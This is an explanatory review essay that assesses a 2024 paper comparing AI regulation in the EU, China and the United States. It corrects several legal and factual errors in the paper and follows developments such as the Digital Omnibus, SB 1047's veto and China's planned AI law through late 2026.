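# Katherine Elkins and co-authors on AI regulation in the EU, China and the United States

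## What is the paper, and how does it compare the three regimes?

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), by Jon Chun, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Katherine Elkins, compares how the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each approach. The European Union passed a single large law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. China issued narrower regulations, on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and then on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. The United States passed no general AI statute. Instead, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave federal agencies over one hundred AI tasks, and some states passed their own laws.

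Chun and colleagues posted the paper on 5 October 2024 on arXiv, an open server for research papers. It has 36 pages, with 11 figures and tables. Its only version is inconsistent about SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models. The abstract and introduction treat the bill as awaiting a decision, but a later section reports the governor's veto of 29 September.

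According to a note at the end of the paper, Schroeder de Witt, of Oxford University, wrote the part on the EU. Chun wrote the part on China, and Chun and Elkins, both of Kenyon College in Ohio, wrote the part on the United States. All three reviewed each other's work, but each "takes responsibility for the content of their own". No one is named as the writer of the abstract, the short overview of AI governance or the conclusion, so it seems fair to treat those as joint work. Some of the strongest statements about Europe are in the American part, where Chun and Elkins contrast the EU with the United States, so Schroeder de Witt is not responsible for them.

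Elkins trained as a literary scholar and is a professor of humanities and comparative literature. According to Kenyon College, Elkins also leads the team representing the Modern Language Association, a body of language and literature scholars, in the AI consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Chun is also on the team.

### The terms

The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) describes an early choice for lawmakers who want to regulate AI. They can write one set of rules for all sectors, which is called horizontal regulation, or separate rules for each sector or use. A horizontal law might require human oversight of every risky system, whether it screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. China's regulation on recommendation algorithms, by contrast, bars companies from setting overly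 demanding workloads for delivery drivers. That requirement would make no sense for deepfake generators, so China wrote a separate regulation for them.

Both forms have difficulty with general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, trace the term as a regulatory concept to the AI Act and explain why such models are hard to regulate. Training fixes what a model can do, every product built on it inherits those abilities, and nobody can see all of them by looking at one product. So a regulator may want duties that attach to the model itself, however it is later used. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder still to regulate because the developer has no practical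 way to take them back.

To decide which models deserve the strictest duties, lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single sum or multiplication. According to *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's answers to common questions about the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can set the presumption aside for a particular model, or designate a smaller one. Ten thousand processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under twelve days to reach that threshold. SB 1047 started from 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. The largest training runs probably passed that figure too in 2025, according to an estimate from the International AI Safety Report cited in Inside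 Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Three contrasts, and China in the middle

In the abstract, Chun and colleagues say the regimes differ on three contrasts: safety against innovation, cooperation against competition, and trust in central authority against trust in a decentralised market of self-interested parties.

Elkins and her co-authors discuss the tension between safety and innovation throughout the paper, usually as the worry that strict rules will reduce investment in a country and slow its progress. They distinguish the regimes mainly by the contrast between central authority and the market. They make little use of the contrast between cooperation and competition, and never say which regime leans which way on it. They also use "competition" inconsistently, sometimes for competition between firms or Chinese provinces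 and sometimes for competition between the United States and China.

The EU has the most centralized approach of the three. It sets general rules from the top down and grades them by the risk of a system's use. The United States distributes authority among federal agencies, states and even cities, each handling the part it knows. Chun and Elkins trace this to an old American distrust of concentrated power, which also produced the checks and balances between the branches of government. China is less centralized than the EU but more so than the United States. It has "the appearance of centralized regulatory control", in the words of the joint overview, but leaves a good deal to provinces and local markets.

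Chun gives a reason a government might want such a hybrid. A universal law like the AI Act is coherent, but its abstract language postpones the hard work of applying it to messy cases. Sector-by-sector rules lack that coherence, but they draw on specialists who can turn a goal into something clear and enforceable. On Chun's reading, China seeks both advantages. It issues guidance from the top on safety and social harmony, writes separate regulations for each use, and lets local competition drive innovation.

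This is a useful first map, though which country falls in the middle depends heavily on what is being compared. China is a hybrid in terms of who holds power. But when the Carnegie Endowment compared how broadly each law applies, it put the EU towards the horizontal end, China towards the other, and the United States as the blend. Chun agrees that China writes rules use by use, and counts this as a resemblance to America.

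The regimes at the two ends of the line also fit their labels only partly. Chun and Elkins note that an executive order is rather top-down, closer to how Brussels and Beijing work than to the usual American route through Congress. Executive Order 14110, their main example of the distributed approach, came from one office and assigned tasks to more than fifty federal bodies. The EU leaves much of the precise content of its rules to technical standards bodies and part of the enforcement to member states.

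### Bradford's three models

A year earlier, in *Digital Empires* (2023), the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford classified the same three powers' approaches to digital regulation as a whole. She calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven. Chun and colleagues also call the American approach market-driven. They cite an earlier Bradford book, on how EU rules spread abroad, but not *Digital Empires*.

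Chun and colleagues mostly classify the three regimes by where decisions get made, while Bradford classifies them by what a government puts first when it has to choose. In her scheme, the United States favors the market, China the government's own interests, and the EU citizens' rights, so China is a type of its own rather than a midpoint between the other two. Chun and colleagues treat China's leniency towards small firms as the American element of a mixed approach. Bradford describes the earlier light touch towards Chinese technology companies as part of a bargain in which the companies were allowed to grow and in return carried out surveillance and control for the Communist Party. Chun and colleagues also report that the authorities came down hard on firms that had grown powerful enough to challenge them, which fits Bradford's account at least as well as it fits a blend of Europe and America.

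Bradford's scheme also has problems with fit, which Huq (2025) discusses in a long review, *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*. In April 2024 the supposedly market-driven United States ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A month later Colorado enacted a broad AI law that, like the AI Act, grades duties by risk. Bradford concedes that each model keeps aspects of the others and claims only that each government tends to fall back on its own instincts under pressure. Chun and colleagues need to make the same concession, because "the US approach" in October 2024 covered a White House, a Congress and fifty state legislatures that disagreed with one another about AI.

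### Preventive and permissive rules

Chun and Elkins also contrast when the law intervenes, calling the EU's model preventive and the American one permissive. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company with a new tool for screening job applicants will have to assess and document the tool and provide for human oversight before selling it. In the United States, on Chun and Elkins's account, the company can sell the tool and police itself, and existing laws against abusive, illegal or negligent practices deal with any harm afterwards.

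This seems basically right as a description of hiring tools. But Chun and Elkins also make the broader claim that European rules "prohibit activities unless explicitly permitted". That is wrong, because the Act permits AI systems by default and lists exceptions. Schroeder de Witt contradicts the claim in the EU part of the same paper, writing that the Act leaves systems with little or no risk unregulated, although other EU law still covers them. EU institutions describe the Act the same way. The European Commission calls the banned uses "a very limited set" and says that most AI systems face no additional legal obligations. The Council of the EU gives spam filters and AI-powered games as examples of what people can use freely.

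The phrase fits poorly even within the exceptions. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An independent body may have to assess some types of system. The provider assesses the rest itself, and no authority issues a permit. The Act does contain a rule that forbids things unless explicitly authorised, but it binds governments. The opening recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

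China's regime comes closest to the phrase, at least as Chun describes it. Developers of generative models there must pass an official review and register the model before the public can use it.

The contrast is therefore too broad. European law acts earlier than American law on high-risk uses and the largest general-purpose models, but not on the great majority of AI systems. The mistake probably arose partly because two authors described a law that a third had read for the paper, and nobody reconciled the two passages.

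### What kind of study this is

The paper is a descriptive reading of laws and commentary on them, with no methods section. Chun and colleagues do not say how they chose the laws they discuss, why they relied on some commentators over others, or what evidence would have changed their minds. Their sources range from statutes and government pages to law-firm notes and newspaper reports. The account of how negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP relies on a podcast interview, and the claim that China is lenient with smaller firms cites a lecture on YouTube. The claims may still be true, and a podcast with someone who was at the negotiations can be better evidence than a press release. But a second team with the same question could easily have chosen different sources and reached different conclusions.

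The authors include a table that ranks the policy areas in Executive Order 14110 by how many requirements and agencies each one has. This is the closest they come to scoring anything, and they do nothing similar for the EU or China.

Later studies use stricter procedures. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare eight jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States. They score each on fixed criteria, tie every score to a specific provision, and record the cutoff date and any missing evidence. They also evaluate all of a government's official instruments, because looking only at the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. Schwab and colleagues code individual provisions and count the confirmed absence of a rule as data, just as they count a rule. Their twenty jurisdictions include the EU but not the United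 States or China.

The point about whole sets of instruments applies to the 2024 comparison. The AI Act is a statute that binds companies, Executive Order 14110 was mainly a list of instructions to federal agencies, and the Chinese material mixes binding regulations with industrial policy. Chun and Elkins also discuss bills in Congress and state laws, so their comparison is not strictly between single documents. Still, when they call the American strategy more extensive in its implementation details than the European one, they are comparing instructions for civil servants with a law that carries penalties.

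The paper's failure to measure outcomes is easier to excuse. Prabhakar and colleagues do not estimate outcomes either, and say so. The EU had no outcomes to measure in October 2024, because the AI Act's first prohibitions applied only from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Any claims the paper makes about the Act's effects on innovation or safety were therefore forecasts at the time.

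## How does the paper judge the EU and China, and do the judgments hold?

Schroeder de Witt's part on the EU is mostly description, so the paper's judgments of the AI Act come from elsewhere. In the joint conclusion, Chun and colleagues credit the Act with a coherent framework that covers every sector. They also report that critics accuse it of stifling innovation, using ambiguous language and failing to anticipate how hard the rules would be to apply to very different uses. They do not name these critics there or say whether they agree with them.

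Schroeder de Witt adds adaptability to the Act's strengths. Legislators deliberately left many details vague so that officials could fill them in as the technology changed. In the China part, Chun counts the same vagueness against the Act. Both points have merit, and events since 2024 give some idea of which matters more.

### How the AI Act works

The Act mainly sorts AI systems by their intended use. It prohibits a few uses outright, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. It allows high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but places most of its obligations on them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage risks, govern its data properly, arrange for human oversight, write technical documentation and keep monitoring the system after selling it. Chatbots and similar systems have a lighter duty, which is to tell people they are dealing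 with AI, and the Act leaves most other systems alone. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output.

Sorting by use works badly for a large language model, which has no single use. Schroeder de Witt explains that the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, surprised European policymakers, and that negotiators then added separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must give documentation to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further safety and security duties.

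The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk was a compromise. Schroeder de Witt reports that the European Parliament and the Commission had demanded 10^24 and 10^26, presumably in that order, since a lower threshold covers more models. Giving up a factor of ten each was a reasonable way to end the negotiation, but it doesn't make the number an estimate of where models become dangerous. Schroeder de Witt also presents the threshold as the definition of a systemic-risk model, although exceeding it only creates a presumption of systemic risk.

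The paper's account of the open-source exemption is mostly right. Under Article 53(2), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a provider is exempt from two duties if it meets certain conditions. It doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. To qualify, it must publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. A company that offers its weights for download but forbids modification would not qualify. Exempt providers must still meet the duties on copyright and the training summary. Systemic-risk models, which worry regulators most, get no exemption, so the rule helps smaller open projects.

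Schroeder de Witt confuses two bodies of law when explaining the copyright duty, describing the EU's 2019 copyright directive as extending the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, to copyright owners. The GDPR protects personal data. Copyright owners can keep their work out of training data by reserving their rights under copyright law, and model providers have to respect those reservations.

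### Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition

The most serious legal error in the EU part is Schroeder de Witt's claim that AI systems that do not disclose themselves to users, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily data) and deepfakes "are all likewise prohibited" under Article 5.

Most of this is legal, subject to a duty to disclose. *Article 50*, which the European Commission has put online, requires a chatbot's provider to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for satire or fiction. *Article 5* bans systems that infer emotions, but only in workplaces and education, and with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition elsewhere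 as high-risk. The ban on biometric categorisation covers only systems that deduce certain protected characteristics. A shop may therefore use cameras to read its customers' moods if it informs them and the system meets the high-risk rules once they apply, although the paper implies that it may not.

The sentence is badly worded, and Schroeder de Witt may have meant that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are illegal only when nobody informs the people exposed to them. That would be closer to the law, but the sentence would still cite the wrong article and be wrong about deepfakes. This reading would also fit poorly with the paper's account of limited-risk systems two paragraphs later, where chatbots have only transparency duties.

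Schroeder de Witt seems to have worked from several versions of the Act. The EU part cites an "Article C" and an "Article D", although the final Act numbers its articles from 1 to 113. The reference list gives the regulation's number as 2024/123 instead of 2024/1689 and links to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Using several versions would explain the odd numbering, but probably not the mistake about prohibitions.

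The EU has since prohibited one kind of deepfake. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Ordinary deepfakes remain legal if the person using the system discloses them.

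### The Brussels Effect

Schroeder de Witt also discusses the Act's influence abroad, using Bradford's idea of the Brussels Effect. The EU market is so large that foreign companies often follow its rules everywhere, even where local law requires less. Other governments may also copy EU rules into their own laws.

The paper's only example of a government copying EU digital law is impossible. Schroeder de Witt writes that the Philippines took the right to be forgotten from the GDPR into its Data Privacy Act of 2012, but the EU didn't adopt the GDPR until 2016. Governments may well copy EU law, but the paper gives no other evidence that they do.

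Schroeder de Witt bases the prediction that the AI Act will have a similar effect largely on Almada and Radu (2024), *The Brussels Side-Effect*, a surprising choice given the article's subtitle, "How the AI Act Can Reduce the Global Reach of EU Policy". The article does support the prediction in part. It examines five conditions for a Brussels Effect and finds that the EU has the market size and the expertise, and that companies cannot easily escape the Act without giving up European customers. The other two conditions hold only in some cases. EU rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, which is true mainly of prohibited uses, some aspects of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models. Selling one version worldwide also has to be cheaper for companies than making a separate one for Europe. That may well be true of a general-purpose model, which costs a great deal to train, but it is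 plainly false of a prohibited system, which a company can go on selling wherever it is legal.

Almada and Radu therefore expect a "limited" Brussels Effect, strongest for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Their main argument is that even this success would have a drawback. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act as a product safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Many rights violations do not fit that formula, such as those in which practices that each do little damage add up to serious harm. If companies and governments around the world adopt the EU's standards and assume that doing so protects people's rights, they will spread the text of European law without all of the values behind it.

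So Schroeder de Witt's citation is about half right, because it omits the word "limited" and the article's main argument. The omission matters because Schroeder de Witt praises the mixture of product safety and fundamental rights as an innovation, while Almada and Radu think this mixture will fail. A year later, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) again expected the Act to have limited reach as a global standard. These forecasts have not been properly tested, because most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply even in Europe.

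### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The criticism that the Act would be hard to implement has held up best. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves European standards bodies to turn those terms into requirements that an engineer can check. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without those standards, a company has to interpret the general terms itself, and regulators may disagree with its interpretation.

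European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how late the standards are. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

By then legislators had already postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus. The research service dates its adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, gives later dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026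 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council concede much of what the critics had said in the law's opening recitals. They blame late standards and delays in setting up national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They rewrite the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many products count as high-risk, because the original was not clear enough for providers to apply. They also take AI in machinery out of most of the Act's direct requirements and have the Commission write equivalent ones into the machinery regulation, calling this a "sectoral approach". Because these changes come from the institutions that wrote the Act, they are strong evidence for the criticisms that its language is ambiguous and that it covers very different uses.

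It is much weaker evidence that the Act stifles innovation. The high-risk rules have never applied, so any harm so far would have to come from companies anticipating them. That is possible, but the recitals contain no measurements of it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". If so, the same problem will return in December 2027. Raposo's argument is also about what the rules require, and nobody will know what they cost until companies have to follow them.

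The Act's adaptability looks mixed. Officials can adjust technical criteria as models change, but moving a plainly unworkable deadline took a full legislative procedure, which only just finished in time. Enforcement has been slow too. The prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, and about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them, with powers scattered among many national bodies. The Omnibus centralises some of these powers by giving the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

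The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form of quality management, which the Act previously allowed only for the very smallest. According to Chun, China also goes easier on small firms, but it does so informally and despite much stricter written rules.

### China's registration system

Chun judges that China has, on paper, perhaps the most onerous requirements of the three regimes. A company must complete three steps before releasing an advanced model such as Baidu's language model ERNIE.

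China's process starts with registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other bodies review the model, and once they approve it, the company registers it for public use. A model for healthcare or finance may also need approval from that sector's regulator.

The company's training data must also come from lawful sources, be labeled and documented so that they can be traced, and comply with privacy law. They may not include politically sensitive material that could disrupt public order, and finding such material often takes manual checks. They must include foreign-language content, which Chun says is meant to make Chinese models more competitive abroad.

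The last step is a set of compliance obligations, including audits, error monitoring and reporting. Chun also puts a security assessment and algorithm registration in this step, although the assessment has to happen before launch.

These requirements are hard to rank against the EU's on a single scale of strictness. Most providers of high-risk systems in the EU assess their own compliance, whereas in China the state decides whether a system can be released to the public. China's requirements also include censorship, which Chun's table lists explicitly and which has no counterpart in the AI Act.

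### Who has to comply

According to Chun, enforcement is much laxer than the written rules. Chun relies mainly on the legal scholar Angela Zhang, citing Zhang's book *High Wire* and a recorded lecture. On this account, regulators expect full compliance from dominant companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. They give smaller firms informal leeway, and a start-up can avoid attention as long as it has no large public presence. Chun adds that the top leadership usually steps in only when something starts to look destabilising, and that its penalties can then be surprisingly harsh.

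The government has a clear motive for this. Its industrial policy supports 10,000 "Little Giants", small and mid-sized firms that it regards as an important source of innovation. Subsidising these firms while overloading them with paperwork would make little sense.

But the evidence in the paper is thin. Chun does not name any small company that broke the AI rules and went unpunished. The examples of harsh enforcement are the 2020 to 2022 penalties against Alibaba and the financial company Ant Group, along with crackdowns on real estate and education. China's rules on deepfakes and generative AI took effect only in 2023, so these cases are weak evidence of how regulators enforce them. Some of the apparent leniency may be built into the rules. If a company has to register a model only before the public can use it, a start-up with no public product may have nothing to register.

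If Chun and Zhang are right, the strength and the weakness that the paper finds in China's system both come from officials' discretion over enforcement. Chun credits the system with combining strict rules and room for innovation, but the co-authors warn in their joint conclusion that uneven enforcement invites accusations of capriciousness. Officials create that room by choosing not to apply the rules, and they can change their minds. China publishes no threshold at which a growing firm loses this leeway, whereas a European firm can look up whether it counts as small. The Omnibus also extends some relief to companies that have just outgrown that category.

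### Registered models and economic growth

Chun uses registration figures to argue that strict central regulation slows innovation. By March 2024 China had registered 546 AI models, of which only 70 were large language models. Chun contrasts this with "over 500,000 open-source LLMs" on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform that China blocks.

The comparison does not work because an entry in the Chinese register is something a company got approval to offer to the public, while an entry on Hugging Face is a set of files that someone uploaded. Anybody can upload a model there, including a slightly altered copy of another, and many of the models are not language models. A fairer comparison would set the seventy approved language models against the number that companies offered to the public in the United States or Europe, which was certainly far below 500,000. Seventy also looks less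 meagre given that the rules on generative AI were under seven months old. If all the approvals came in that time, regulators were approving about ten language models a month.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with Chun's own account of enforcement. If small firms do operate below the regulators' notice, the register misses many of their models, and a low count is a poor measure of how much innovation is going on.

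Citing the International Monetary Fund, Chun also writes that China led the world's largest economies with growth of 5.2%, and that some of this success "is attributed to" industrial policy and a flexible regulatory framework. The ranking is wrong because India, which should count as one of the largest economies, grew faster in 2023. The causal claim would be weak even if the ranking were right. Growth in a single year depends on property, exports, public spending and much else, and the generative AI rules were in force for less than five months of 2023. Chun does not say who makes the attribution or how to separate the effect of AI regulation from everything else. The joint conclusion makes a stronger claim, again without evidence, that the hybrid approach "has led to" technological breakthroughs and economic successes.

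### The planned AI law

In 2024 Chun listed a comprehensive Chinese AI law as expected in 2024 or 2025, but noted that the outcome was uncertain. The caution was justified, because China still had no such law on 4 November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The report covers a press conference the day before, at which Wang Ruomeng, an official of China's main economic planning agency, said that work on a basic, comprehensive AI law would speed up. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, but the report gives no dates. On 6 November, China's legislature adopted a batch of new laws. The list in People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) includes no AI law, and its only item on AI is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

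China still regulates AI use by use, as Chun described. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, defend this approach in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that rules for particular sectors are more precise than comprehensive laws, which they consider too general. Chun makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. They want a national law to come later, once courts, local legislation and pilot schemes have shown what works. They also propose moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment from administrative regulations into higher-level law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. If that happens, small firms may have less leeway than Chun described.

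## How do Elkins and Chun judge the United States, and what has happened since?

Chun and Elkins focus their discussion of the United States on two texts, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. They considered the order the most comprehensive AI regulation the country had produced by then. SB 1047 would have gone further by placing duties directly on companies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill days before the paper appeared, and President Trump revoked the order less than four months after the paper's publication. Later events are still a good test of the paper's argument about how America regulates.

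### Using the agencies that already exist

The federal government already regulates most of the fields in which people use AI. In consumer protection alone, one agency deals with unfair business practices, another with dangerous products and a third with financial services. Their staff know these fields and have laws to enforce, so Chun and Elkins think it makes sense for them to handle AI questions too. The EU, by contrast, set up a new AI Office. Chun and Elkins add that spreading authority among agencies reduces layers of bureaucracy and balances competing interests.

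They conclude that the American strategy is "arguably more immediately actionable" than the AI Act. Many of the order's tasks had deadlines of 180 or 270 days, and the White House announced that agencies had met both. This is decent evidence that agencies move quickly on a president's orders, but much weaker evidence that AI companies changed their behavior, because most of the tasks ended in a report, a guideline or an appointment inside the government.

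The order did require developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training with more than 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. Chun and Elkins leave out this important duty, although it is the part of the order most like SB 1047.

Elkins and Chun also rely on companies to police themselves, citing the "notable success" of self-regulation in online advertising, cybersecurity and other technology sectors. They name organisations in each sector but give no measure of success. The two they name in cybersecurity, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are federal agencies, so they are poor examples of self-regulation.

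In their joint conclusion, Chun and colleagues report that critics find the American approach too dependent on self-regulation and open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They do not develop either point. Capture deserved more attention because it bears directly on the case for expert agencies. People who know an industry well have often worked in it, and they depend on its companies for information. Dividing authority among fifty bodies makes it harder for one company to get its way everywhere, but a company that cares about a single sector needs to win over only one regulator.

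Chun and Elkins's main example of cooperation with industry is the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, but they get its history slightly wrong. They say NIST established it in January 2024, but the Commerce Department had announced it on 1 November 2023, and named its leadership and launched its consortium of outside members in February 2024. They also date NIST's "initial" framework for managing AI risks to April 2024. NIST published that framework in January 2023, nine months before the order. They were probably thinking of the draft supplement on generative AI that NIST released in April 2024.

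### Counting the order's tasks

Chun and Elkins's ranking of the order's tasks covers eight policy areas, and many federal bodies appear in more than one.

| Policy area | Requirements | Federal entities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal use of AI | 29 | 40 |
| Safety and security | 27 | 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | 10 |
| AI bias and civil rights | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | 5 |
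| Privacy | 6 | 9 |
| International leadership | 6 | 7 |
| Worker support | 4 | 2 |

They suggest, cautiously, that the ranking gives "a loose sense of priorities". It is very loose, because the count gives a request for a report the same weight as the duty to disclose the largest training runs. The count also depends on what a president can do without Congress. A president can order federal agencies to change their own use of AI, which probably explains why that area comes first, but cannot rewrite employment law, so worker support could have been a high priority and still have produced only four tasks.

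Chun and Elkins credit the order with directly addressing unemployment, which they say the AI Act does not do. The low figure for workers weakens this claim, since by their own count the order did least in that area.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models based on the size of their training run, regardless of how people later used them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 FLOP of computing, at a cost of over $100 million.

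Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees take concerns to the authorities without retaliation.

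Chun and Elkins outline all of this correctly but miss some limits that matter to the debate. They call the shutdown requirement one of the most controversial provisions, and report fears that it could disrupt services that depend on a model. The bill required developers to take the risk of disrupting infrastructure into account. It also limited a full shutdown to training and the copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model's weights would not have had to switch off everyone else's copies.

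They also say that penalties depended on the cost of the computing used in training, but they don't give the amounts. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the computing cost $100 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a late audit report alone, the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance, but not to impose these penalties.

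Some details in the paper are wrong. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means adapting it with further training. Chun and Elkins give the threshold for these models as $100 million and 10^25 FLOP, but it was $10 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $20 million and used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt a covered model would have taken on a developer's full duties under the bill, but none under the paper's version of it.

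Chun and Elkins write that amendments removed the "know your customer" requirements, but the California Legislature kept a section requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. Chun and Elkins mention these checks themselves a few pages later. They also write that the exact details of the safety protocol "are not provided", although the bill lists nine things the protocol must do. Their reference list says they accessed the bill on 1 May 2024, and legislators amended it several times after that, which may explain some of these discrepancies.

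The introduction gives 3 September as the date the bill passed, but according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), that is the date of the final text. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The section that ends with the veto still calls the bill's future "somewhat uncertain" near its start and explains what developers must do if it becomes law.

### Who supported the bill

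An appendix lists the bill's supporters and opponents to show that the split "does not follow traditional dividing lines". Among the leading AI companies, it lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters and Meta and Google as opponents.

But OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but wanted federal rules in place of a "patchwork of state laws", partly because dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) also lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents, and describes Anthropic's support as cautious.

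With that correction, three of the four companies opposed the bill and one cautiously supported it, which looks much more like an ordinary dispute between an industry and a regulator. The authors' point holds up better for academics and politicians, who did divide in unusual ways. (The appendix also calls the bill's sponsor "Anthony Wiener" and makes Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House, a senator.)

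### Why Newsom vetoed it

Chun and Elkins report that Newsom objected to standards based only on a model's size and computation, and his veto message supports this (Newsom, 2024). He argues that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objects that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when they were used for the most basic tasks, while ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

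This amounts to a preference for sorting AI by use, as the AI Act mainly does. That approach is hard to apply to catastrophic misuse, which SB 1047 was about. A hospital or an employer can tell a regulator what it uses a model for, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not. If the danger is what a model can do for anyone who gets hold of it, the rules have to cover developers, and training computation is a crude but workable way to choose which ones. Chun and Elkins expected the veto to prompt more discussion of such metrics, but they do not say which side has the better argument.

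They also expected the debate to influence later state and federal rules and to make companies take safety more seriously. Newsom had not ruled out another attempt, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

### Llama 3.1 under the three regimes

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model, in July 2024, while California was still amending SB 1047. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was roughly:

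6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This exceeds the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives Meta no open-source exemption. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, the Act gave the company until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 1047 would not have covered the model. Meta could have trained a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens before reaching the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill's separate rule for fine-tuning would not have covered adapted versions either, because it applied only to adaptations of covered models. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 also started at 10^26 FLOP, so the main American rules in the paper, federal and state, would have placed no obligations on Meta for one of the most capable open-weight models of its time.

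In China, what matters is whether a company offers the model to the public, regardless of the amount of computation. A company that wanted to build a public chatbot on Llama would first have to complete the security assessment, review and registration that Chun describes in the paper. The rules on training data would be harder to meet, because Meta chose that data and has not published it, so a Chinese company could hardly document where it came from. A Chinese standards committee addressed the issue more directly in February 2024, when it issued technical requirements telling providers to build only on foundation models that were already registered.

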